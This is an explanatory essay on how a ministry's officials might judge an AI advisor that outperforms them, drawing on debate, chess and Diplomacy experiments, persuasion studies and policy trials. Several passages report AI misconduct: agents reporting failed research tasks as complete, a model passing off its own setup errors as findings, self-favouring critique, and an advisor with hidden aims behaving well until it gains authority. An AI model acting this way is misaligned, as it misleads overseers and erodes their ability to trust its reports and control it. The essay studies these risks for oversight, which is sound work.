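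If the farm ministry asked its advisor to compare its resettlement plan with a modest one by the ministry's officials, the advisor might therefore favour its own plan even if the officials' was better. The ministry would do better to use a critic from a different developer, though two companies' models may still share blind spots if they were trained on much of the same text.

An advisor's statement that it has finished and checked its work deserves even less weight. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that in one set of tests, AI agents failed at research tasks in 849 runs but still ended 641 of them with a message that the work was complete.

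A critic's bias matters less if officials use the critic to find faults rather than to grade plans. If the critic points to the word "salt" in a drilling log, for example, an official can open the log and see it without having to trust the critic. Officials learn much less when the critic finds nothing.

### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges who is right. Supporters of debate hope that a judge who couldn't evaluate a whole plan can still decide a narrow dispute within it. Suppose one system argues that village 412 has enough water, and the other disagrees, citing a drilling log that shows salt. The first replies that the salt was in another well. The judge now only has to find out which well the log describes, which doesn't require understanding groundwater.

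Debate helps only if the dispute reaches something the judge can check. A disagreement over whether families will accept the planting calendar may never reach that point, and the more persuasive side may win. Debate also can't supply facts that neither side has. If no record mentions that the river dries up, two excellent debaters could argue about the site without ever raising it. Letting a villager take part might help more than adding a third AI system.

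Carlsmith's doubt about string theory also applies to debate, since hearing AI systems argue wouldn't make ordinary workers competent judges of physics. Carlsmith is more optimistic about AI systems that are only about as good as top human experts, because other experts can already evaluate work at that level. Debate is therefore likely to help the ministry most while the capability gap is still fairly small.

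Courts offer some evidence about debate, but it is hard to interpret. In the discussion of Wentworth's halting example, one participant argued that jurors' unreliability suggests a lawyer can point out a real flaw in the other side's case and still fail to convince ordinary people. Another thought it more likely that jurors misunderstand the legal rules or choose to ignore them than that they try to follow the rules and fail.

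### Which parts of a plan people can evaluate

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields they can track a number, such as a program's error rate. Ordinary science requires more judgement, but people can check that judgement against experiments and mathematics, and scientists widely agree on many questions. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debate, people can only think and argue, and they disagree far more persistently.

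The resettlement plan contains all of these. Officials can check the budget's arithmetic. Maize yields on village soil are a matter of ordinary science if somebody plants a test field. Whether it is right to move families who would rather stay is a conceptual question, which a crop trial can't answer. Carlsmith also counts a question as conceptual if no test is available before people have to decide. By that standard, if a ministry approves the plan without testing it, many practical questions become conceptual.

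AI systems are also weaker at open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. This is partly because developers can train a system far more easily when a computer can mark its answers. METR's recent tests are consistent with this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

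The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round of tests, reported by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the two leading models met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. That round also shows how a model's poor judgement can go unnoticed. One of the two models, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their limit on text too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which someone who read only the conclusion could easily have believed.

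The advisor may therefore make its worst mistakes in the parts of the plan that the ministry's officials find hardest to check, such as how people will respond to the move. But the capability gap between the advisor and the officials is probably smaller there than in crop modelling, so they have less reason to defer. An official who thinks families will hate the new villages shouldn't drop the objection just because the advisor is brilliant at mathematics.

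When officials can't evaluate a plan, they can still evaluate what produced it. Carlsmith notes that people routinely do this with colleagues. A scientist who can't check every step of a colleague's work often has good evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. Officials have less evidence of this kind about an AI system. They can watch how it behaves on tasks they can check, and researchers may be able to learn something from its internal workings. But an advisor that could tell which of its claims officials can check might be careful only about those.

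## Judging the advisor by its rivals and its record

Suppose the farm ministry consults a second advisor, built by another company, and this rival recommends leaving families where they are and building roads to their farms. Officials can't work out for themselves which plan would produce more food, but they might still tell which advisor deserves more trust, as patients try to do when two doctors disagree about an operation.

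In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between disagreeing experts without first becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. All five are harder to use when the experts are AI systems.

| Evidence | What it can show about a human expert | What changes with an AI advisor |
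|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether the expert can answer objections | Fluent answers cost almost nothing to produce |
| Agreement | That several people reached the same view separately | Similar training data can lead to the same mistakes |
| Credentials | That other experts have trained and tested this one | Standard tests may not resemble planning |
| Interests | Who pays the expert, and for what | The developer's interests are visible, but the effects of training are not |
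| Track record | How often past answers proved right | The record may belong to an older model or an easier task |

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but can notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of expertise. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject. An AI advisor can reply smoothly to anything, so officials should ignore how smooth its replies are.

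Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The ministry could ask whether either advisor's developer would also sell the software for running 800 new villages.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later and more sceptical reply, accepts that novices have little hope of settling the disputed issue themselves, but doubts that they will reliably do better by judging the experts instead. Whether they do depends a good deal on which evidence they use.

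### When several advisors agree

If ten advisors endorse the resettlement, each of the other nine adds support to the first only if it would have been more likely to disagree had the first been wrong. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's word. The same would be true if each follower copied the guru only some of the time, provided they were as likely to copy a false belief as a true one.

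Suppose officials think a river is equally likely to last through the dry season or fail. An advisor predicts that it will last in 80 percent of cases where it does and in 20 percent of cases where it fails. One such prediction raises the chance that the river will last from 50 to 80 percent. If three equally accurate advisors with unrelated errors all predict that it will last, the chance is 98 percent.

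Now suppose that half of each advisor's mistakes come from one faulty map that all three used. Each advisor is as accurate as before, but when all three say the river will last, the chance that they are right is only about 83 percent. The second and third opinions together have added 3 percentage points.

Recent evidence suggests that related AI models share errors. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked various models to rank 30 new ventures by how much money each would raise from the public. The rankings by different versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, excluding the smallest, correlated with one another at 0.80 or more. Accurate rankings would also resemble each other, but these correlated with the actual results at only about 0.7. If their errors had been unrelated, the rankings would have correlated with one another at roughly 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The models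 therefore seem to have often erred in the same direction, although some of those shared errors may reflect luck that nobody could have predicted.

A second opinion from the same family of models is therefore worth little. One from another developer is probably worth more if the ministry gives it different records, and a villager who has seen the riverbed dry doesn't depend on the map. Disagreement between advisors also helps, since officials can use it to choose which rivers to inspect.

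### Taking advice from stronger players

The ministry's position is easy to imitate in chess. A weak player can't find the best move, but the game soon shows whether the advice was good. In 2023 members of an online forum tried this in *Deception Chess*. A player rated very roughly 800 to 900 faced a chess program that the organiser estimated at 1200 to 1300. Three advisors, rated about 1500 to 1600, discussed each move with him. One wanted him to win and two secretly wanted him to lose.

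He won, but afterwards he was 70 percent confident that one of the dishonest advisors was the honest one. He had concentrated on judging moves, which he found much easier than thinking of them, and he treated agreement among all three advisors as a strong signal. That rule was sound because any move all three supported had the honest advisor's support. It is less safe for the ministry, which doesn't know that any of its advisors is honest.

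The player was also lucky. The dishonest advisor he trusted had planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray him late, but the program played so badly that the chance never came. At one point this advisor invented a threat to the player's queen to scare him away from what looked like the best move. The threat turned out to be real, so the lie saved him from a serious mistake. But suspicion also led him to turn down a good sacrifice that the honest advisor recommended.

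In a second game, a beginner with advisors rated about 1900 lost. He was running out of time when he captured a piece on a dishonest advisor's suggestion, although the honest one insisted that it was a terrible blunder. The advisors could explain very little to him beyond the next move or two, so they argued from general principles, and the honest advisor had trouble making a better case than the others. We would expect this if a larger capability gap makes honest advice harder to recognise. But the beginner was also short of time and confused about how to write down moves, and the organiser held only two games, which is too few to show which of these factors mattered.

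In a larger experiment on advice without deliberate deception, *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) recruited 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon. For each of 20 positions, players chose one of four answers to say which side was better and by how much. They then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. One adviser was a strong player who got 75 percent of the positions right, and the other was a casual player who got 15 percent right.

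After seeing the strong player's answers, the weaker half of the participants improved from 31 to 43 percent correct. The researchers estimate that they would have gained another 30 percentage points if they had followed advice whenever it was likely to be better than their own judgement. Even when they knew the advisor was the strong player, they kept their own answer in almost half of the cases where they disagreed. When the researchers hid the advisor's identity, they found no evidence that participants could tell good advice from bad. The participants played the game seriously, so officials with no training in crop science would probably find it even harder to judge the advice they get.

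Overseers may also prefer a weaker advisor because it thinks more like them. Suppose an official always makes the obvious choice, which is right in seven of ten decisions. An advisor that always recommends the obvious choice will agree with the official all ten times. A better advisor that is always right will agree only seven times, and the official will count its three best answers as errors. The Lebanese players' attachment to their first answers makes this plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and the players mostly ignored the casual player too.

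### Who gained from advice in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics than chess is. Seven players negotiate alliances, write their moves in secret and reveal them together. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) had Cicero, an AI system that plays the game better than people do, advise 41 players over twelve games. On each turn, they randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, both, or neither.

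Novices who had never played before accepted 32.6 percent of the suggested moves, while veterans accepted 6.4 percent. Both groups mostly ignored the suggested messages. Players tended to gain most when they received both kinds of advice, and novices who received both did about as well as veterans. Receiving only messages was associated with slightly worse results. Gu and colleagues think advice can help even players who reject it, because it gives them something to consider.

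By contrast, AI advice seemed to harm struggling business owners in Kenya, perhaps because they had to pick the good suggestions from a mixed list. Most of Cicero's moves were strong, so a novice could take them almost at random and still benefit. If that explains the difference, people with little judgement of their own gain from an advisor only when it is reliably good, and the ministry is trying to find out whether its advisor is.

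The veterans may have had good reasons for refusing. Cicero sometimes recommended attacking a country the player wanted as an ally, because its advice reflected its own idea of how to win. A ministry that wants to keep villages together might likewise reject a plan that would split them, no matter how well the plan served the aim the advisor had assumed. The study tested only one advisor, which wasn't trying to mislead anybody, so it offers little evidence about how to choose between rival advisors.

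### Why a convincing case proves little

An official's being convinced by an advisor is evidence that a plan is good only if the advisor would have been less convincing about a bad plan. Suppose the advisor can persuade the official of 60 percent of sound plans and 55 percent of unsound ones. If the official began with even odds that the plan was sound, being persuaded should raise that estimate from 50 to 52 percent.

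*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in thousands of written conversations about British policy. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen their topics and prepared for them, but the AI systems still shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than they did.

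The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

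Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, where AI systems argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The systems could substantially strengthen or weaken belief, and people who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. This is encouraging if the ministry controls the advisor's instructions and can confirm that the advisor follows them.

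AI persuasion looks much weaker in everyday life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, since chatbots can't make people sit through such conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no evidence that the effects measured in studies have appeared in everyday life.

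This is less comforting for a ministry than for voters, because officials who ask an advisor to defend its plan have chosen the openly persuasive conversation, and they may have it every day for a month. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked people again, typically ten months later, but the ministry might have moved 100,000 families by then.

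Warning officials beforehand may not be enough. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of policy issues, found that disclosing this intent did reduce persuasion. One version of its warning also showed people the chatbot's instructions, which may be more useful than a general caution. The ministry could also limit the advisor to a few sourced claims at a time and let officials check them before the conversation continues. Officials would receive less information but would be more likely to notice false claims.

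### What eighteen successes prove

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because people can often recognise a right answer they couldn't have found. Farmers can judge a weather service this way. Few people can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for how much to infer from such a record. If an advisor has succeeded s times in n attempts, the chance that it will succeed next time is

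(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 18 successes and no failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 19/20, or 95 percent, chance that the advisor's next plan will succeed. The rule assumes that, before any plans are tried, every success rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. An advisor whose true rate is p will succeed 18 times in a row with probability p¹⁸, so this record makes high rates much more plausible than low ones. Averaging the possible rates, each weighted by p¹⁸, gives the integral of p¹⁹ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of p¹⁸ over the same range, which is (1/20) ÷ (1/19) = 19/20.

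| Successes without a failure | Chance that the next plan succeeds | Time needed, at five years per plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None |
| 3 | 80% | 15 years |
| 8 | 90% | 40 years |
| 18 | 95% | 90 years |
| 98 | 99% | 490 years |

The last column assumes that the plans are tried one after another. Eighteen countries could each try a plan at the same time, but developers replace their models much more often than every five years, so the record would describe an advisor that nobody used any more. Sweeping plans are also rare, so an advisor will usually have no record of them. Laplace's rule then gives an even chance of success, which is only its starting assumption. An overseer who began more sceptically, as if the advisor had already had one success and nine failures, would put the chance of success after 18 successes at 19/28, or 68 percent.

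Even a long record is useful only if the next plan is similar to the past ones. Eighteen good recommendations about planting dates show that an advisor understands planting dates, but they are very weak evidence that it can predict whether families will leave their homes or share a well. If all 18 came from one rainy year, they are closer to a single success, because the same rain may have made up for bad advice each time. Small trials of the new plan could give the ministry a more relevant record than the advisor's past advice on other subjects.

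A dishonest advisor might also build up a good record on purpose, as the one in the first chess game did. If an advisor behaves well until the stakes are high enough, its small successes are no evidence about the large plan. In *AI as Strategist*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) models organisations that might let an AI system set strategy. He suggests widening the system's authority as it proves effective, at different speeds for different kinds of decision. Keeping the kinds separate is sensible, since overseers shouldn't defer to an advisor about resettlement just because it did well with fertiliser. But if success brings more authority, an advisor with hidden aims has a reason to behave well until it has enough authority to pursue them.

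People learn from an advisor's record only if they find out how its advice turned out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five puzzles with an AI assistant that argued for either the right or the wrong answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the wrong one 48 percent of the time and the reliable one 38 percent. Their trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. A ministry that waits five years for results is in much the same position as the participants who never saw the answers, however long and pleasant its working relationship with its advisor.

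### How well AI systems forecast

An advisor builds up a record faster with forecasts than with plans. The venture study by Csaszar and colleagues is useful because the models couldn't have seen the answers. The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They published the predictions before anyone knew the results.

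The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked 79 percent of project pairs correctly. The best of three investors with business-school training ranked 67 percent correctly, and the combined judgement of 346 managers got 56 percent right, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. With only 30 projects, the gap between the best model and the best investor could be partly due to chance. The models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

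Anthropic's Claude models came near the bottom of the AI systems in this test, although they scored among the best on most common benchmarks. An overseer who chose an advisor by its benchmark scores could therefore have chosen badly. Neither combined forecasts nor teams of people and AI beat the best single model. Averaging forecasts could still be safer for a ministry, because nobody knew which model would be best before the results came in.

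The task differed from the ministry's. Everyone worked from AI-written summaries of about 500 words, so nobody could use what the summaries left out. The results arrived within weeks, and the forecasts didn't affect them. Critics cited by Csaszar and colleagues argue that strategy often depends on seeing a situation in a new way, and that systems trained on past cases will miss the turning points that matter most. The Kickstarter results weaken the claim that AI systems can't judge uncertain ventures, but they don't show whether those systems would recognize such turning points.

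The ministry could run a similar contest between its rival advisors, asking each to forecast maize prices, rainfall and district harvests that officials will soon see anyway. If one advisor is right 79 percent of the time and the other 67 percent, it takes roughly a hundred independent questions before the difference is clearly more than luck. Questions about harvests in a hundred neighbouring districts wouldn't be enough, because one drought would affect them all. The winner would have shown that it understands the country's current farming conditions, which is useful to know, but the resettlement would change many of them.

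*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an optimistic essay about AI systems as strategic thinkers, suggests further testing them by having them play complex strategy games or predict what particular experts would conclude after thinking a question over. A commenter on the essay proposes recording an AI system's advice now and asking a more trusted system to grade it in ten years. Success in games has the same weakness as success with planting dates, because games have fixed rules and a score. Grading old advice would be more relevant. A government that began keeping such records today would give its successors better evidence, but it couldn't use the grades to decide about the 400,000 households.

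## What a small trial reveals about a large plan

The farm ministry could test the resettlement plan itself, not only its advisor, by building a few of the 800 villages first. A *trial* like this carries out a plan on part of its intended scale to learn whether it works. People argued for such trials long before AI advisors existed.

### Popper and Lindblom on small steps

In a 1940 lecture, which the blogger leontrolski reprinted in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022), the philosopher Karl Popper contrasted two kinds of reformer. The Utopian engineer draws up a blueprint for a whole society and works towards it. The piecemeal engineer tries to reduce the worst existing evils by changing one institution at a time. Popper defended the piecemeal approach, mainly because he thought people could learn to judge a blueprint for a whole society only through experience, and nobody had enough experience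 of planning on that scale. He accepted that engineers can design an entire factory on paper, but argued that they can do this only because they have already made their mistakes on earlier machines.

Popper also thought that sweeping plans make it harder to notice what is going wrong. Rebuilding a society causes years of hardship, so its rulers have to ignore many complaints, and they suppress reasonable ones along with the unreasonable. Stalin's government did this when it treated reports of hunger as sabotage.

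One objection is that small experiments are unrealistic. Popper agreed that a socialist experiment in an isolated village would show little about how socialism works in a normal society. But he thought reformers could change a single institution within ordinary life. On this view, the ministry would learn more from selling the new seed to farmers where they already live than from a model village cut off from the market.

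This advice is harder to follow when the parts of a plan depend on one another. Suppose a road alone raises a family's income by 5 percent, and the seed alone lowers it by 5 percent because the fertiliser arrives late. Together they raise it by 30 percent. A ministry that tested them separately would build the road and drop the seed. To avoid this, it would have to test the road, the seed and the combination in different places, and leave some places unchanged. Ten such parts have 1,024 combinations, so the ministry could test only the few that seem most important.

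The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a related case in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). *"Muddling Through"?*, a page of University of Utah course notes, describes the two methods he compared. In the "root" method, officials settle their aims and then look for the best means, considering every important factor and often relying heavily on theory. In the "branch" method, they choose aims and means together through a series of limited comparisons. They usually count a policy as good if people can agree on it, even for different reasons. The branch method neglects important outcomes and alternatives, so officials have to keep comparing and correcting.

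An AI advisor weakens part of Lindblom's case because it can consider far more outcomes than an office of clerks could, but it does less to resolve disagreements about aims. A farmer who wants to keep her goats and a minister who wants maize for the towns might both accept a road, even if they never agree about what the countryside is for.

A government that considers only small changes risks never discovering that a very different arrangement would be better. Rapid, sweeping change can succeed, as it did when Japan's rulers remade the country after 1868.

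### Drawing lots

*Policy changes should be rolled out gradually*, a 2026 proposal, sets out how a legislature could test most of its laws. It borrows the idea from software companies, which release even a minor change to a few users first and make sure they can undo it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Legislators choose the units, such as schools or districts, to which the law will apply at first. The bill states how the law works while only some units have it, and what undoing it would involve.
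2. An oversight committee decides how many units to include, how long the trial will last and what will count as success.
3. The committee draws lots to pick the units.
4. It collects data on the law's effects, which it can compare with what happens in the other units.
5. At the end, it extends the law to the whole country, repeals it or prolongs the trial, which it can do only a limited number of times.

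If officials picked the places for the trial themselves, they might choose ones that would have done well anyway. When they draw lots, wet and dry places are equally likely to end up in either group, so a large difference between the groups later is probably due to the plan. Fixing the criteria for success beforehand stops officials from pointing to new schools instead if the harvest is bad.

Drawing lots works only with enough units. Suppose village incomes change for many reasons, and the changes vary between villages with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With ten new villages and ten comparison areas, luck alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 points between the two groups (30 × √(2/10)), so officials could easily mistake a real gain of 20 points for chance. With forty of each, the typical difference due to luck would be about 7 points. Interviewing more families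 in each village helps much less, since families in the same village share the same well and the same rain.

The proposal's author checked the procedure against ten British acts of Parliament from 2026. Three suited it well, including one on schools and one on policing. Five would fit awkwardly, including a tobacco law that people could get around by buying cigarettes in an area without it. The procedure wouldn't work for a pensions act, and the tenth act only paid for a memorial.

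The author thinks governments are unlikely to adopt the idea because ministers want results before the next election. Ministers also have a reason to make their changes hard to undo, and a new government can more easily cancel a law that applies in only a few places. The author suggests starting by requiring trials for a random share of acts.

### Forty years of policy trials in China

Few countries have tried out policies as systematically as China. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 trials that central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. The commission that oversees many of these trials says the sites should be fairly representative of the country. But in 80.7 percent of the trials, the sites were richer on average than the places that didn't take part.

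This was partly because officials' careers depended on the results. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22.3 percent more likely to be promoted, and leaders with more to gain from promotion joined more trials. When a ministry's new minister had once worked in a province, that province received 28.8 percent more of the ministry's trials. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias towards richer places to conflicts of interest like these. Places with recent unrest were also less likely to host trials, although people there might have been quickest to object to a bad policy.

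Local governments also tried harder during trials, spending about 5 percent more than usual on the policy area being tested. Other places did not increase their spending this way when the policy reached them. The central government didn't fully account for any of this. If a county's land revenue doubled by luck during a trial, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national, even though the extra money had nothing to do with how good the policy was.

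Policies that became national had a 74 percent smaller effect on local economic growth in the new places than at the trial sites. If the ministry's results shrank as much, a gain of 20 percent in the trial villages would become about 5 percent elsewhere. Economic growth is a crude measure of policies that often had other aims, so this figure is only a warning. The study also doesn't show that China would have done better without trials. The government never adopted 46 percent of the policies nationally, and some of those would probably have done harm.

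One trial became more informative as it expanded. Between 2003 and 2013, more than 1,100 counties tested a reform that let them deal with their province about money without going through the level of government in between. The early sites were mostly rich counties, which tended to benefit. Later the trial reached poorer counties, which did worse. The researchers calculate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationwide, and the government ended the trial without extending the reform. If the government had decided after two years, it would have seen results mostly from counties that gained.

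This kind of bias occurs outside China too. Tanzania based a national policy on the Ruvuma villages, whose members had joined by choice. Wang and Yang also cite evidence that American energy-saving programmes favoured certain sites. But a study they cite found little such bias in trials of small loans and cash payments that research organisations initiated. The farm ministry might therefore get fairer results if neither its officials nor its advisor chose the sites.

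The advisor's extra effort would matter less, because the ministry could give all 800 villages as much of the advisor's attention as the first few got, at little extra cost. It couldn't do the same with its best engineers.

### Droughts, tired soil and the price of maize

Even a fair trial can miss rare events. If a severe drought comes in one year out of ten, and each year's weather is independent, a two-year trial has an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of missing it. Adding villages in the same region doesn't help, because they share the same weather. If the ministry used three regions whose droughts were unrelated, the chance of seeing no drought in any of them would fall to 53 percent (0.81³), but neighbouring regions often go dry together. In a single region, the ministry would have to run the trial for 22 years to have a 90 percent chance of seeing a drought.

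The ministry could imitate part of a drought instead. For one month, it could pump only as much water as the well would give in a bad year, with a reserve ready, and see how families shared it. It could also grow some maize under covers that keep off the rain. These tests wouldn't show what happens when every village in the region loses its harvest at once and nobody has food to lend.

Slow harm is also easy to miss. Suppose the new maize yields 30 percent more than the old in its first year, but depletes the soil so that each harvest is 2 percent smaller than the last. The second harvest is still 27 percent above the old yield, and ordinary variation in weather would hide the decline. After thirteen years the gain is gone. The ministry could learn of this sooner by testing the soil each year, and it should keep measuring after the trial ends.

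Other effects appear only at full scale. Suppose families who move each grow 1,800 kilograms of maize instead of 1,000 and sell all of it, in a country that buys 2 million tons a year. A trial of 40 villages with 500 households each would add 16,000 tons, or 0.8 percent. The full plan would add 320,000 tons, or 16 percent. If the price falls by 2 percent for every 1 percent of extra maize, it drops by less than 2 percent during the trial but by 32 percent under the full plan. Families who move then earn about 22 percent more from maize, instead of the 77 percent more seen in the trial, and farmers who didn't move earn 32 percent less.

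### Two trials of AI tutors

A fair trial in one place may not predict the results in another. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. In half of the 48 mathematics classes, chosen by lot, teachers used Google's AI tutor in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with the tutor, and then the whole class discussed it. These classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

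*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee schools for two years. Students who had fallen behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, where they could open an AI tutor with one click. They gained only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as students gain from the platform without AI. The median student sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of practice days.

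The students in Sierra Leone had trained teachers who planned lessons around the AI tutor, while students in Tennessee had to decide for themselves to ask for help. A minister who had read only the Sierra Leone report might have ordered AI tutors for every school without accounting for this difference. Research in India also suggests that supervision matters. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 schools that all had access to Khan Academy and credited the learning gains to closer support in using it.

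Some of the difference between the trials may be chance. The Sierra Leone data are consistent with any effect from about 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, a range that includes the Tennessee result. The range is wide partly because the researchers assigned 48 whole classes rather than 1,763 individual students.

The farm ministry should therefore record what happened in each trial village, including how late the seed arrived and how often an adviser visited. If the villages with weekly visits did well and the others didn't, the plan works only if the ministry can afford weekly visits to all 800 villages. The ministry should also test the plan in very different places, as the Green Revolution's breeders did with wheat. And it should report results separately for poorer families, because in Sierra Leone the students who were already good at mathematics gained most.

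### Loosening oversight in stages

Overseers can also give an AI system more freedom in stages. Suppose a health authority lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Each new patient adds evidence here, because patients react to a cream largely independently. A side effect that affects one patient in 200 has a 61 percent chance of not appearing in the first 100 patients, but only an 8 percent chance with the first 500. The ministry doesn't get this benefit with drought, because a drought would strike all its villages together.

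Acne prescriptions are easier to oversee than a social plan in other ways. The physician could have written the prescription, so there is little capability gap. Patients usually know within weeks or months whether a treatment is working, and they can stop using it. One patient's treatment doesn't affect other patients, and the short list limits how badly the system can go wrong.

The ministry could still copy the stages for some decisions. After a hundred good planting dates, the advisor could set the next ones while officials check a sample. But reviewing a decision afterwards does little good once a family's house is gone. For decisions like that, somebody should approve them beforehand, no matter how many villages have gone well.

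### Simulated farmers

The ministry might hope to avoid these problems by trying the plan on simulated families first. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Trial and error reduction*, argue that simulations can reveal how a policy would affect households, companies and regions while officials can still change it. They report that traffic simulation and live data helped Hangzhou, China, raise average travel speeds by around 15 percent. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, notes that governments already rely on climate and epidemic simulations, and cites research in which help from language models made human forecasters 23 percent more accurate, though other studies were less encouraging.

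Traffic is a favourable case. Sensors count cars all day, and engineers soon find out whether a new signal timing works. The ministry has no such data about how resettled families behave. Zhou and Liu don't compare any simulated population with real people facing an unfamiliar policy, which is the evidence the ministry would need. They do describe a failure with a related cause. When Britain cancelled its exams during the Covid-19 pandemic, the regulator used an algorithm that combined teachers' assessments with each school's past results. It marked down students at schools with weak records, even those who were doing well. Simulated farmers based on the ministry's register could go wrong in a similar way, because they would own only the goats that real farmers had registered.

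Simulations are more useful for what trials miss. The ministry could simulate a thousand droughts, or have all 400,000 households sell their maize in the same month. The results would depend on assumptions about how people behave, some of which a trial could supply. The ministry could also publish the simulation's predictions before the trial starts. If the simulation predicted that 10 percent of families would refuse to move and 40 percent did, officials would know not to trust its forecasts for the remaining villages.

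Both works conclude that simulations should support human judgement, not replace it. Zhou and Liu add that a model can't settle questions of fairness. Even if every simulated family prospered, that wouldn't mean any real family had agreed to move.

### A trial for the resettlement plan

To begin a trial of the resettlement plan, an independent committee could draw 120 of the advisor's 800 sites by lot, including some from every rainfall zone. A second public draw would sort them into three groups of 40. In one group, the ministry would build the new villages. In another, it would bring roads and the new seed to families where they already live, much as the rival advisor suggested. The third group would carry on as before. Each new village would get the same budget and staff as it would under the full plan.

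The ministry would offer families near a new village the chance to move there, and they could refuse without losing any service they already have. Those who moved could go back within three seasons, and the ministry would keep their old houses and fields for them until then. If too few families accepted to fill a village, the ministry would learn that it probably couldn't move 365 families a day without force.

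Families who accept the offer may differ from those who refuse it, for example by being poorer, so the committee should compare everyone who received an offer with everyone in the areas that carried on as before. If half the families accept, and the whole group ends up 5 percent better off, then the families who moved gained about 10 percent. This assumes that the offer made no difference to those who refused.

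The committee must also track families who move and then leave. If 100 of a village's 500 families leave after losing 30 percent of their income, while the other 400 gain 10 percent, the average gain is 2 percent. A survey of only the families who stayed would show an average gain of 10 percent.

The committee would publish its criteria before the draw. The thresholds below are only examples.

| What to measure | Extend the plan if | Pause and investigate if |
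|---|---|---|
| Food, including goats, beans and wild fruit | Families offered a move eat at least 10 percent more than the comparison group after two harvests | They eat less in any hungry season |
| Water in the driest month | Every village has 20 litres per person a day | Any village has less for a week |
| Families' choices | At least 80 percent of those who moved stay | More than 20 percent leave in the first year |
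| The poorest fifth of families | They are no worse off than similar families elsewhere | They fall 10 percent behind |

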